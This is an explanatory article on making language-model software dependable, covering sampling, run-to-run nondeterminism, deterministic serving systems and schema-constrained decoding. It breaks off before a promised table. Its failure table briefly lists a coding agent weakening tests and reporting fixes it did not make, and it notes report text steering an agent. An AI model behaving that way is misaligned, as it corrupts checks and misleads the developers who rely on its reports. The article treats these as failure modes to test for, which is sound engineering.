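# Building dependable software with language models: structured outputs, disclosure of model capability, and testing when results vary from run to run

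## What makes software built with language models hard to depend on?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text one small piece at a time, following patterns it learned from a very large body of writing. Software developers use these models to write code that becomes part of an ordinary program, and they also build programs that call a model while running, for instance to sort incoming messages. In both uses, the same request can give a different result each time, and a wrong result usually looks as finished as a right one. Conventional programs mostly don't have these problems.

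A team that maintains a spreadsheet program might receive this bug report: "Export closes the program when a sheet has more than 1,000 rows, and the file comes out empty." A model reads the report and returns a record with two fields, the component at fault (editor, export, sync or login) and the severity (critical, major, minor or trivial). An agent, meaning a model that can run commands and edit files through surrounding software, takes the record and writes a patch, a proposed change to the code. A test suite runs on the patched program, and a developer reads the change and approves or rejects it. *Past, Present, and Future of Bug Tracking in the Generative AI Era* (Torun, Demircan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fuller version of this pipeline, in which agents also try to reproduce the fault and ask the user for missing details. The proposal is mostly a design for the future, though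 the paper reports early trials of some parts.

### Tokens and temperature

Before a model can process the report, software splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. A token averages about 3.5 English characters for Claude models, according to the *Glossary* published by their developer, Anthropic, so the export report comes to roughly 27 tokens. The model uses these tokens to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end. Each pick becomes part of the input for all later picks, so one different token early on can lead to a quite different answer.

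Temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token. At temperature *T*, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the model has reached the severity field of the export record and assigns 60% to critical, 30% to major and 10% to minor (treating each label as one token), four runs in ten at temperature 1 will return something other than critical. The probabilities become about 78%, 20% and 2% at temperature 0.5, and about 47%, 33% and 19% at temperature 2. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token.

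Most documentation therefore recommends a low temperature for facts, code and structured output, as the University of New Mexico notes in its teaching material on language models. This helps less than one would expect. Anthropic warns that identical inputs can give different outputs even at temperature 0, because of how the hardware does arithmetic and schedules work. Some leading models also no longer offer the setting. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave temperature out of their requests.

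Because OpenAI's GPT-5 did not let users set the temperature, *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) included a small experiment in which the model wrote test cases for the same 43 requirements three times. The overall success rate stayed close to 96% in every run, but for ten of the requirements the number of valid test cases changed between runs. A team that looked only at the overall rate would have missed this variation.

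### From model to agent

A model on its own answers one prompt and stops, with no memory between calls, according to Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026). An agent harness, also called a scaffold, is the software that turns the model into an agent by supplying instructions, tools and memory and calling the model repeatedly.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model returns either a request for a tool call, such as running a shell command, or a final message, which ends the cycle. The harness executes any requested call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. To fix the export fault, the agent might search for the export function, read the file, edit it,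 run the tests, read a failure and edit again. A single request can involve hundreds of tool calls. The model picks tokens again on every pass, so two runs on the same report can open different files and end in different patches.

An agent's final message is also weak evidence of what it did. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a booking agent that ends with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Similarly, a closing message that the export crash is fixed gives the spreadsheet team little assurance until someone exports a sheet of 1,001 rows. Mistakes also carry forward. If the record names sync instead of export, the agent may spend its whole run in the wrong part of the code. Anthropic concludes that testing "an agent" always means testing the harness and the model together. A success rate measured with one harness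 may not hold in another.

### Code written once, and calls made on every request

When a model writes code, the variation stops once someone saves the file. The patched export function is ordinary program text, no less predictable than code a person wrote. Developers can check it with compilers, test suites, automated analysis, and review by a colleague. It is unclear whether those checks are strong enough to catch a plausible patch that does not fix the fault, and whether a person needs to read the code at all. Some developers accept it unread, a practice known as vibe coding.

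When a program calls a model at run time, the model's output keeps varying for as long as the program is in use, and nobody can review in advance the record it will return for a future report. The program therefore has to check on every call that the output has the two required fields and that their values are on the allowed lists, and it has to handle any output that fails. The team also tests the step statistically, by running it many times before release on reports whose answers it knows and by continuing to count errors after release.

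A single system can need both kinds of checking. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) finds that ordinary unit tests, which feed a component chosen inputs and compare the results, suit an agent's tools, memory and knowledge bases because these behave the same way each time. The model's behavior varies, so while a unit test can check the code that stores the severity record in a database, the model call that produces the record needs a measured error rate.

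The patch-writing agent produces code, so the team needs to run each patch through the test suite, as it would any other code. The pipeline also runs the agent afresh for every report, so the team needs to know how often the agent's patches are good.

### What ordinary testing takes for granted

An ordinary software test pairs an input with an expected output. For example, a test might export a sheet of 1,001 rows and check that the file contains 1,001 rows. If the test passes once, it should keep passing until somebody changes the code, the data or the machine, so one run is enough. According to *AI Assurance* (2026), traditional quality assurance rests on the single assumption that the same input will produce the same output.

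A test of a model call can pass on one run and fail on the next even when nothing has changed. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares this to what programmers call a flaky test, one that can both pass and fail on the same code. The comparison only partly fits, because engineers usually treat flakiness as a fault in the test or its environment, while a model call varies in its own output. Engineers usually fix a flaky test or rerun it until it passes, but rerunning a test of a model call hides the variation. A call that is right 60% of the time will pass at least once in three independent attempts about 94% of the time.

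Free text is also hard to check. As *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) explains, two answers can mean the same thing in different words, so comparing them character by character rejects good ones. Some outputs in the bug pipeline can still be checked exactly, although *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes strict assertions about model output as nearly impossible. Severity has four permitted values, so a program can compare the returned value with a reference label. But one comparison is not enough to judge the step, because results vary from run to run. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) notes that correct behaviour for such systems is often defined statistically. A test of this kind could require, for example, the right component on at least 95% of trials over a fixed set of reports.

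Engineers can also test how outputs relate to each other, an older technique that *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* recommends as a foundation. For example, adding "thanks in advance" to the export report should not change the severity assigned to it, whatever the right severity is.

The whole pipeline still needs testing, since parts that pass separately can fail together, as *AI Assurance* also warns. For example, a record can be well formed but wrongly name sync as the cause of a crash in export. The agent may then make a harmless improvement to the sync code, and every sync test may pass, while export still crashes.

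### Why 90% can be good enough or far too low

If the classification step gets 90% of records right and the team receives 200 reports a week, about 20 records a week will be wrong. If a developer sees each record beside the original report, most of those errors take a few seconds to correct and the step still saves work. If the records go straight into a queue that nobody checks, a fault that destroys users' files may stay labelled "trivial" for weeks, and the team won't know which 20 records to distrust. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an agent that gets nine tasks in ten right but fails unpredictably on the rest can be a good assistant and still be unfit to run unsupervised. They credit human checking for the wide adoption of coding assistants despite their imperfect reliability. This reasoning assumes that the person checks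 carefully and that checking takes less effort than doing the job.

Whether failures are predictable matters as much as how often they happen. Two classifiers could both be right on 90% of reports, yet one fails whenever a report consists of a pasted error log and almost never otherwise, while the other fails at random. With the first, the team can send pasted logs to a person and automate the rest. With the second, the team can't tell in advance which reports need a person. The classifiers have the same capability, meaning what they can do on average, but differ in reliability, meaning how consistently and predictably they do it under stated conditions. An average score can't show this difference, so Rabanser and colleagues measure reliability separately from accuracy, using twelve metrics.

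### What a claim of reliability has to contain

Engineers who certify aircraft or power stations have long treated reliability as something one must state precisely before one can measure it. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, carry that practice over to AI. On their account a claim of reliability is valid only if it comes with three things:

- a failure definition, which covers wrong outcomes and also unacceptable conduct on the way to a right one, such as an unauthorized action
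- an operating envelope, meaning the users, inputs, tools and other conditions for which the claim holds
- documented evidence, from tests before release and from monitoring afterwards.

The claim "Our triage model is 95% accurate" contains none of these in usable form. A proper claim might be that no more than 5% of records in a month name a component other than the one where developers eventually fix the fault. It would cover English-language reports about the desktop program, processed with a given prompt and a given model snapshot (a fixed, dated version of a model). The evidence would be repeated runs on old reports with known fixes, together with the error count from live use. Pan and colleagues would also count the system's behaviour as reliable if it detected that it lacked the information to decide and passed the report to a person.

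A bug's severity is harder to determine than its component because people disagree about it. Kanatov, Bayan and Boranbayev (2026), in *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs*, cite earlier work on three open-source projects in which about half of the duplicate reports had different severities, even though they described the same problem. In their own collection, from the programming tool Eclipse, two thirds of reports have the default label "normal", which many reporters never change. A model that matched such labels perfectly would reproduce many arbitrary ones. Before the spreadsheet team can say how often the model is wrong, it has to decide what counts as a wrong severity, perhaps by having two developers label a sample using written definitions.

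Failure counts also need to be divided by how much the system was used. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with records of self-driving cars tested in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo had 224 disengagements, in which the car left autonomous mode, and Zoox had 58. But per thousand miles, Waymo had 0.083 and Zoox had 0.593, about seven times as many. Similarly, twelve bad patches in a month could be a very good or very bad result, depending on how many patches the agent wrote.

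Finally, evidence about a system goes out of date when the system changes, because it describes only one configuration. Pan and colleagues hold that developers should record any change of prompt, model, tool or workflow and retest whatever it affects. If the spreadsheet team adds "printing" to the list of components, last month's error rate was measured on a different system. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* points out that providers frequently update their models, sometimes without explicit version numbers, so the team may not know that something changed.

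### Where the bug pipeline can fail

| Step | Intended result | Ways it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Report arrives | A usable description of the fault | The user omits the steps or the version; the text contains instructions that steer the agent |
| Model returns a record | Correct component and severity | Software cannot read the output; a value is not on the allowed list; a value is allowed but wrong |
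| Agent writes a patch | A change that removes the fault | The agent edits the wrong component, touches unrelated files, loops without finishing, or reports a fix it did not make |
| Tests run | Bad patches fail | No test exercises the reported fault; the agent has weakened a test; a test is flaky |
| Developer approves | A person catches what the tests missed | The reviewer overlooks the risky line or approves from habit |

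An allowed but wrong value is the most awkward failure in the second row because a format check can't catch it. Kanatov and colleagues tried a prompt much like the one this pipeline needs, which defined each severity level and asked for a single field in JSON, a common text format for data. They tested two small open models from 2024, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on 2,000 Eclipse reports. They scored them with macro-F1, which measures how completely and accurately a classifier identifies each severity level, then averages the results over the four levels to give a score from 0 to 1. The prompted models scored 0.305 and 0.321, below all six simple word-frequency classifiers tested. Training the models further on 16,000 labelled reports improved their scores, but even the better one, Llama 3 at 0.526, found only 36% of the critical reports. The study did not test current leading models, which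 are far stronger. Its results are a warning about small models that a team might run on its own machines, though the inconsistent labels would cause problems for a model of any size.

The last two rows deserve more suspicion than they usually get, because those steps are supposed to catch everything else. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) opens with an agent that has finished a change, with the tests passing and a reviewer looking at a compact list of edits. The record may still not show whether another run would have ended the same way, whether the tests exercised the relevant behaviour, or whether the reviewer saw the riskiest decisions. For the export fault, suppose the test suite contains only sheets of 100 rows. It passes both before and after the patch, so the developer learns almost nothing about sheets of more than 1,000 rows from passing tests and a tidy eight-line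 change.

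## Why does the same prompt give different results, and can this be prevented?

Two runs of the bug pipeline on the same report can give different results for four reasons. The software may pick different tokens at random, which engineers call sampling. Slight differences in the model's arithmetic may change the probabilities before the software picks a token. A tool may return something different to the agent, for instance if a colleague has edited a file since the last run. Or the provider may have changed the model. OpenAI's *Changelog* records such a change on 24 November 2026 for the name "chat-latest", which points to the latest model in ChatGPT.

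Sampling is the easiest of these to control. Its randomness comes from a routine that turns a starting number, the seed, into a sequence of random-looking numbers. The same seed always produces the same sequence, so a fixed seed should repeat every pick, even at a high temperature. Temperature 0 should also make the output repeatable because it removes the random picks. Both methods rely on the model computing exactly the same probabilities each time, which it doesn't do on most servers.

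### Why the order of an addition matters

Computers store most non-whole numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest after every operation. Suppose a format keeps three significant digits and a program has to add 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it first gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. The next two fours are rounded away in the same way, so the total stays at 1,000. If the program adds the numbers in pairs instead, the first pair gives 1,000 and the second gives 8. Their sum is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The exact answer is 1,012, so both results are wrong, and they differ only because the program added the numbers in a different order.

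*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example of addition order changing a sum in BF16, a 16-bit format commonly used for language models. The numbers are 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The next BF16 number above 1 is about 1.0078, so a sum between 1 and about 1.0039 rounds down to 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 to that gives 1.0043, which rounds up to about 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1, and adding 0.0027 to that gives 1 again. In FP32, a 32-bit format with much finer steps, both orders give the same result.

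### How other users' requests change the sum

A model server handles many requests together in a batch, because a GPU (a chip that performs many calculations in parallel) would otherwise sit partly idle. The routines that run on the GPU, called kernels, divide the work differently for different batch sizes. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a kernel that adds four numbers for each request using two processing units. For a single request, the kernel gives each unit two of the numbers and then adds the two subtotals. For four requests, there is enough work to keep both units busy without splitting any request, so one unit adds all four numbers for a request from left to right. With the numbers above, the same request would get 1,010 when processed alone and 1,000 when processed in a batch of four.

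The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. The arithmetic for the spreadsheet team's request may therefore differ slightly between a busy afternoon and night, although other users' text does not enter the calculation.

A rounding error usually doesn't change which token is chosen, because the most probable one is far enough ahead. It matters when two tokens are nearly tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, two runs produced the same text up to a point where one gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the other gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. At temperature 0, the runs continued with different words and diverged from there. If "export" and "sync" were that close in the export report's record, traffic on the server could determine which part of the code the agent went on to edit.

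A server that received exactly the same set of requests would return exactly the same answers. The results look random to a user because that user controls only one request in the batch. People often attribute the variation to the GPU's concurrent threads. Thousands of them run at once, and if each adds its number to the total as soon as it finishes, the order varies by chance. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) shows why this explanation is incomplete. A GPU that multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times returned exactly the same bits every time, even though it used concurrent threads. Some kernels do add numbers in order of arrival, but a model doesn't normally need them to compute the next token.

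Moving the model to ordinary processors would not prevent the variation, because servers that run on them have the same problem. Developers can keep parallel computation as long as the order of addition does not depend on batch size. Thinking Machines Lab quotes a passage from the paper by Yuan and colleagues as an example of the incomplete explanation. The paper's measurements still hold, because the experimenters changed the batch size and hardware directly.

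### How much answers differ at temperature 0

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, they diverged: 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are true, so this first difference was harmless. When the lab switched to kernels that add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

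Yuan and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) measured how such differences affect accuracy. They ran four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters at temperature 0 on twelve server set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The effect was largest for a version of Qwen 7B that DeepSeek had trained to write out long reasoning before answering. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, its accuracy varied across the set-ups with a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points in BF16. The standard deviation was 5.74 points in FP16, a 16-bit format with somewhat finer steps, and zero in FP32. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which answers without long reasoning, the BF16 standard deviation was 1.71 points.

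The 9-point figure amounts to fewer than three AIME'24 problems, since each is worth 3.3 points. On the much larger MATH500 set, the same reasoning model's accuracy varied by only about 1 point in BF16, even though the text of more than 90% of its answers differed between set-ups. Evidently, most of these differences either didn't change whether the final answer was correct or cancelled out over many problems. A team that always uses the same type and number of GPUs should also see less variation than there was in this experiment.

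Longer outputs are more likely to differ between runs. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, sent 350 requests to Llama 3.1 8B one at a time and then again under ordinary mixed traffic. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference almost no tokens matched at the same position. The bug record is perhaps 20 tokens long, so there are few chances for a near tie unless the model reasons at length first. An agent that writes tens of thousands of tokens while fixing the export fault will encounter many near ties, and its runs will probably diverge.

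### Making a server repeatable

An operator could process every request alone, which fixes the batch size at one, but this makes the server far slower. The operator could also use higher precision, but according to Yuan and colleagues, FP32 takes twice the memory and twice the time of BF16. Their method, LayerCast, stores the model in 16 bits and converts each part to 32 bits just before using it, which takes 34% less memory than full FP32. Higher precision makes changed tokens rare but does not rule them out, and about 2% of the MATH500 answers still diverged in FP32.

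Batch-invariant kernels remove the cause by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, has a mode that uses them, which its *Batch Invariance* page still describes as beta. An operator can turn it on with a single setting on supported NVIDIA, AMD or Intel hardware. A request with a fixed seed then returns the same text each time, even at temperature 0.7.

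Fixing the order slows the model down, because no single order suits every batch size. In a test by Thinking Machines Lab, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds on ordinary vLLM and 42 seconds with the lab's better set of batch-invariant kernels. Gond and colleagues found that the deterministic mode of SGLang, another serving program, produced 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second on large offline jobs. When they ran eleven requests together and only one needed a repeatable answer, SGLang had to put all eleven through the slower kernels, and its output fell by 56%.

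LLM-42, the system that Gond and colleagues built, avoids this by checking tokens after generating them. They call the method verified speculation:

1. The server generates a few dozen tokens in the ordinary fast way, with the batch size varying as usual.
2. It runs the same model over those tokens again in one pass of a fixed size, so that the additions always happen in the same order.
3. It keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, takes the checking pass's token at that position, and discards the rest.
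4. It resumes generation from there. The user receives only tokens that have passed the check.

Checking many tokens in one pass takes much less computation than generating them one by one, and only requests marked as deterministic need the check. In the test with eleven requests, LLM-42 ran within 3% of the ordinary speed.

CORUN, by Zhao and colleagues, keeps the fast kernels and fixes the batch size instead. Most kernels treat every position in a batch alike, so a request's result stays the same as long as the batch size is constant. CORUN processes each new prompt alone, then generates tokens for all active requests in a batch of fixed size, 256 in the experiments, and fills empty places with dummy tokens. It produced 15% to 324% more tokens per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. However, the dummy tokens waste computation when few requests are active. With a single active request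 and more than 64 places to fill, CORUN was slower than the batch-invariant mode.

LLM-42 is the better choice for mixed traffic, in which only a few requests need repeatable answers. Zhao and colleagues accept this, and also recommend it for services whose load rises and falls. CORUN suits work in which every request must be repeatable and the server stays full, such as large evaluation runs and reinforcement learning (training in which a model generates many answers and learns from their scores).

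The two teams report different results for LLM-42 when every request needs determinism. Gond and colleagues found it faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on all but one workload, where it was 6% slower, while Zhao and colleagues found it slower than both CORUN and vLLM's batch-invariant mode. Each team was testing its own system against a rival, with different models and baselines. The choice of model may explain part of the gap. Zhao's team found that LLM-42 had to discard 18% of tokens on an 8-billion-parameter model but 45% on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. In such a model, a tiny numerical difference can change which parts a token goes through. Gond's team tested only Llama 3.1 8B, which has no such routing, so the low overheads they measured may not carry over to mixture-of-experts models.

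### What a deterministic mode guarantees

Besides varying the batch size, server software may split a long prompt into pieces or reuse saved calculations from an earlier request that began with the same text. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes a definition that covers all of these variations. On one fixed model and set-up, two requests with the same prompt and sampling state must get bit-for-bit identical scores for every possible token, at every position that both reach.

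The existing modes met that definition unevenly. On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode produced matching scores in all 784 comparisons. On Gemma 3 4B, the scores matched in at most 242 of the 296 comparisons that varied the batch, and in none of the 90 that varied how the server split the prompt. Gemma 3 is not on vLLM's list of validated models, so operators should check that list before relying on the mode. A mismatch in the scores does not necessarily change the chosen token, and Qin and colleagues do not treat every mismatch as a bug.

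Their own server, Vosti, has a machine-checked proof that it meets the definition, and it passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. The engine has about 14,000 lines of code, and the proof has about 65,000. The proof assumes that some components work correctly, including the compiler and the GPU. Vosti generates tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant configurations, but it processes prompts more slowly and takes longer over whole sessions than SGLang's deterministic modes.

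Neither CORUN nor Vosti guarantees the same answer on a different type of GPU. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes ReproFuse, a method that does guarantee this by restricting all arithmetic to one standard operation that gives the same result on every chip. Without such a method, a team that switches to a different type of GPU should expect some answers to differ from the ones it has stored.

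### What commercial services promise

All these remedies require control of the server. A team that calls a commercial model over the internet depends on what the provider offers, which is currently not much.

In 2023 OpenAI introduced a seed setting for "mostly deterministic" outputs, along with a system fingerprint, a code that identifies the combination of model and infrastructure behind an answer. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference now marks the seed as deprecated, meaning developers should stop relying on it. The reference describes the setting as best effort and states that "Determinism is not guaranteed." It also recommends a newer interface, Responses, for new projects, but that interface has no seed setting, as a developer points out in the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*. Microsoft's documentation warns that some variation is not uncommon even when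 the seed and the fingerprint both match.

Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* page makes the same best-effort promise, also without a guarantee. Cohere goes further and tells developers that consecutive requests with the same seed will produce the same tokens, but warns that this may stop being true when the model is updated. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, reports that the temperature setting is ignored for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. A developer who asks for temperature 0 there gets no error message and may believe that the setting worked.

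None of these companies promises that a request will give the same answer next year. A team that only needs the same report to produce the same record can save the first record and return it whenever that exact report comes in again. This works with any provider but doesn't help with new reports.

### What a repeatable answer is worth

Determinism is most useful for finding faults. If the pipeline wrongly labels the export report "trivial", a developer with a deterministic server can run it again, get the same label, and change one thing at a time until the label changes. On an ordinary server, the label may be correct on the next run, and the developer learns little. Gond and colleagues add that repeatable output helps isolate serving-software bugs that appear only with certain batches.

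It also allows exact regression tests, which compare new output with stored output. The team could save the records for 200 old reports, rewrite the code that prepares reports for the model, and run the same reports again. Any difference in the records must then come from the rewrite. A difference doesn't prove that the rewrite made the records worse, because even a trivial change to the input can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks.

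Replaying an agent takes more work because the output of its tools becomes part of the prompt. If a test log ends with "finished in 3.41 seconds" on one run and "3.44 seconds" on the next, the model receives two different inputs, and even a deterministic server may return two different patches. To replay a run exactly, the harness has to record what every tool returned and supply those recordings in place of live results.

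Repeatable output can still be wrong. Qin and colleagues point out that a server that gave every token a score of zero and always returned the same token would satisfy their definition. In a less extreme case, a model gives "sync" a probability of 55% and "export" 45% for the export report. At temperature 0 on a deterministic server, it returns "sync" every time. A hundred identical runs look like confidence, even though the two probabilities were close and the answer was wrong.

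The guarantee also covers only the exact prompt. If another user reported the same fault as "the app quits when I save a big sheet as a file", the model would compute new probabilities from those words and might name a different component. Users rarely describe a fault in exactly the same words, so most reports the pipeline receives after release will have no stored answer.

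## How can a model's output be forced to match a schema?

The pipeline needs a usable record for every new report. The program that reads the record can't use one that gives the severity as "high", or one with a friendly sentence in front of it. Developers set out the permitted fields and values in a schema, usually in a language called JSON Schema. A schema for the bug record could look like this:

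```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "component": {"type": "string",
                  "enum": ["editor", "export", "sync", "login"]},
    "severity":  {"type": "string",
                  "enum": ["critical", "major", "minor", "trivial"]}
  },
  "required": ["component", "severity"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

"enum" lists the permitted values, and the last setting forbids extra fields. One matching record is `{"component":"export","severity":"critical"}`. Developers can ask for this format in the prompt, check each answer and retry if it fails, or block every token that would break the format during generation.

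### Asking, checking and asking again

Asking the model to follow a schema takes no extra software, but how well it works depends on the model and the schema. OpenAI reported in *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) that a 2023 version of GPT-4 matched complex schemas less than 40% of the time. Newer models do much better. *Good-Enough Structured Generation* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2025) tested two small commercial models on 9,558 schemas from real software. Without any constraint, GPT-5 nano got 86% right on the first attempt and Gemini 2.5 Flash got 91%. Many of those schemas are far larger than the one for the bug record, and a current model would rarely get the bug record wrong. Still, with 200 reports a week, a 1% failure rate means two unusable records.

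A validator, an ordinary library that compares data with a schema, can catch these failures. The program then calls the model again, either with the same prompt or with the validator's error message added, such as "'high' is not one of the permitted values". With error messages and up to five retries, the two models reached 94% and 98%. The messages helped most on the hardest schemas. On those with more than 500 fields, GPT-5 nano reached 87% when retried with the same prompt and 92% with the error messages.

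After six attempts, 6% of schemas were still unsolved. If every attempt had an independent 86% chance of success, only about one schema in 130,000 would be, so the model must have kept failing on the same schemas. More retries would solve few of these, and the program needs a limit after which it does something else, such as passing the report to a person.

### Blocking tokens one step at a time

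Constrained decoding leaves the model unchanged and intervenes between its calculation of the probabilities and the choice of a token:

1. Before generation starts, the software translates the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which texts are valid. For the bug record, the rules require an opening brace, the name "component", a colon, one of four values, and so on.
2. It turns the grammar into a state machine, which keeps track of how much of the record exists and which characters may come next.
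3. At each step, it uses the current state to mark every token in the model's vocabulary as allowed or disallowed. This list of marks is called a mask.
4. The model computes its probabilities as usual. The software sets those of disallowed tokens to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1.
5. The software picks a token, moves the state machine forward over the token's characters, and returns to step 3. It allows the token that ends the answer only when the record is complete.

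*Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) gives the rescaling as a formula. If the model assigns token *v* the probability *p*(*v*), the token's new probability is *p*(*v*)/*Z* if the mask allows it and 0 otherwise, where *Z* is the sum of *p* over all allowed tokens.

Suppose for now that each label is one token, and that the model has written `{"component":"export","severity":"` and assigns 48% to "critical", 24% to "major", 20% to "high", 6% to "minor" and 2% to "trivial". The schema doesn't allow "high", so its probability is set to zero and the program can't receive it. The other four add up to 80%, and dividing each by 0.8 gives 60%, 30%, 7.5% and 2.5%. "Critical" is still twice as likely as "major".

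Tokens don't line up neatly with the grammar's symbols. A June 2025 post by Guidance, an open-source project that began at Microsoft, shows how the tokenizer for Meta's Llama models splits a short JSON record. One of the tokens is `","`, which closes one value, separates two fields and opens the next field's name. A grammar treats these as three symbols, so the software has to run each token's characters through the state machine to check whether they all fit.

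At the start of the severity value, the mask allows "crit", which can still become "critical", and "m", which could begin "major" or "minor". It also allows a token such as `minor"}`, which completes both the value and the record. It blocks "mild", because the only valid letter after "mi" is "n". If the software picks "m", the next token has to begin with "a" or "i", so a model that would have continued to "moderate" has to finish with "major" or "minor" instead.

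A simple state machine is enough for the bug record, but not for data that can nest to any depth, such as comments whose replies can have replies. For such data, the software also keeps a stack, a list of the brackets it still has to close.

### How engines stay fast

A vocabulary contains between 32,000 and 256,000 tokens, and the software needs a new mask for every token the model generates. According to Guidance, the time available to compute each mask is between 0.1 and 10 milliseconds. Within that limit, the mask adds almost no delay, because an ordinary processor can compute it while the GPU computes the probabilities. The main open-source engines differ in when they do the work of computing masks.

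Outlines prepares its masks before generation begins. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), it converts the schema into a regular expression (a compact pattern for text), converts that into a state machine, and stores a mask for every state. During generation it only has to look masks up. The preparation can be slow. In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) measured typical preparation times of 3.5 to 8 seconds for Outlines. A team that uses one schema for months prepares it once, but an agent whose tools change with every request would have to repeat the preparation each time.

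For each state, XGrammar stores in advance which tokens are always valid and which never are. During generation, it checks only the few whose validity depends on earlier text. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that postpones most of the preparation until generation reaches a given state, and reuses parts that different schemas share. On a collection of tool-calling tasks, this reduced preparation time from over 1,000 milliseconds to about 10. Full answers took at most 6% longer to generate than without constraints.

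llguidance, the engine that Guidance maintains, stores no masks in advance. It arranges the vocabulary as a tree in which tokens with the same first characters share a branch. At the start of the severity value, only the branches for "c", "m" and "t" can be valid, so the engine discards all the others without looking at the tokens on them. Guidance reports an average of about 50 microseconds per mask and a start-up time of 2 milliseconds.

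The developers disagree about which engine is faster. Guidance reports that XGrammar's preparation can take minutes and that a single mask sometimes takes hundreds of milliseconds. Li and colleagues measured llguidance at about 250 microseconds per token in one tool-calling format and over 1,000 in another, and it was slower than their own engine in both. Both reports could be right, because Guidance's figures come from a test with many difficult individual schemas, while those of Li and colleagues come from lists of tools. The bug record is so small that the choice of engine hardly matters.

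Constraints can make generation faster, because often only one continuation is valid. After the opening brace, the bug record has to continue with `"component":"`, so the engine can add those tokens itself, and the model then reads them in a single pass instead of generating them one at a time. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Geng and colleagues measured 15 to 17 milliseconds per token without constraints and 6 to 9 with Guidance, which skips ahead in this way. Outlines, another constraint engine, was slower than unconstrained generation, at 30 to 47 milliseconds per token.

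### What the large providers support

A team that calls a commercial model can't choose the engine, but gets constrained decoding as part of the service. OpenAI introduced it in August 2024 and had switched to llguidance by May 2025, according to Guidance. OpenAI still offers an older option, JSON mode, which guarantees valid JSON but no particular fields. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) compared levels of constraint on about 100 tasks. A grammar built from the schema gave better results than a general JSON grammar for every model, and the general grammar gave better results than no constraint.

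The three large providers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all accept the bug record's schema, but each supports only part of JSON Schema. The table is based on each company's *Structured outputs* documentation as of autumn 2026. For recursive schemas, which allow data to contain more data of the same kind, it also draws on Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API*.

| Feature | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
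|---|---|---|---|
| Optional fields | No, but a field can allow an empty value (null) | Up to 24 per request | Yes |
| Minimum and maximum of a number | Yes | No | Yes |
| Minimum and maximum length of a list | Yes | Only a minimum of 0 or 1 | Yes |
| Regular expressions for text | Yes | Simple ones | Not listed |
| Recursive schemas | Yes | No | Yes |
| Response to an unsupported feature | Error | Error | Not stated |

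OpenAI and Anthropic both guarantee that output matches the schema, with a few exceptions, such as refusals. Google also describes its output as adhering to the schema, but tells developers to always validate the values. Other companies that host models have their own rules. Databricks' *Structured outputs* documentation sets a limit of 64 field names and warns that the service does not enforce length limits, so a model could return a 300-character summary even if the schema restricts it to 80.

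### Does constrained decoding cover enough of JSON Schema?

To find out how these gaps affect real software, Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 schemas from public code, server configuration files, a newspaper's publishing system and other sources. They tested four open-source engines and the services of OpenAI and Google. The engines ran with a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, at temperature 0. They had one attempt per schema, with up to 40 seconds for preparation and another 40 for generation. The table gives the share of schemas in three of the collections for which the output was valid.

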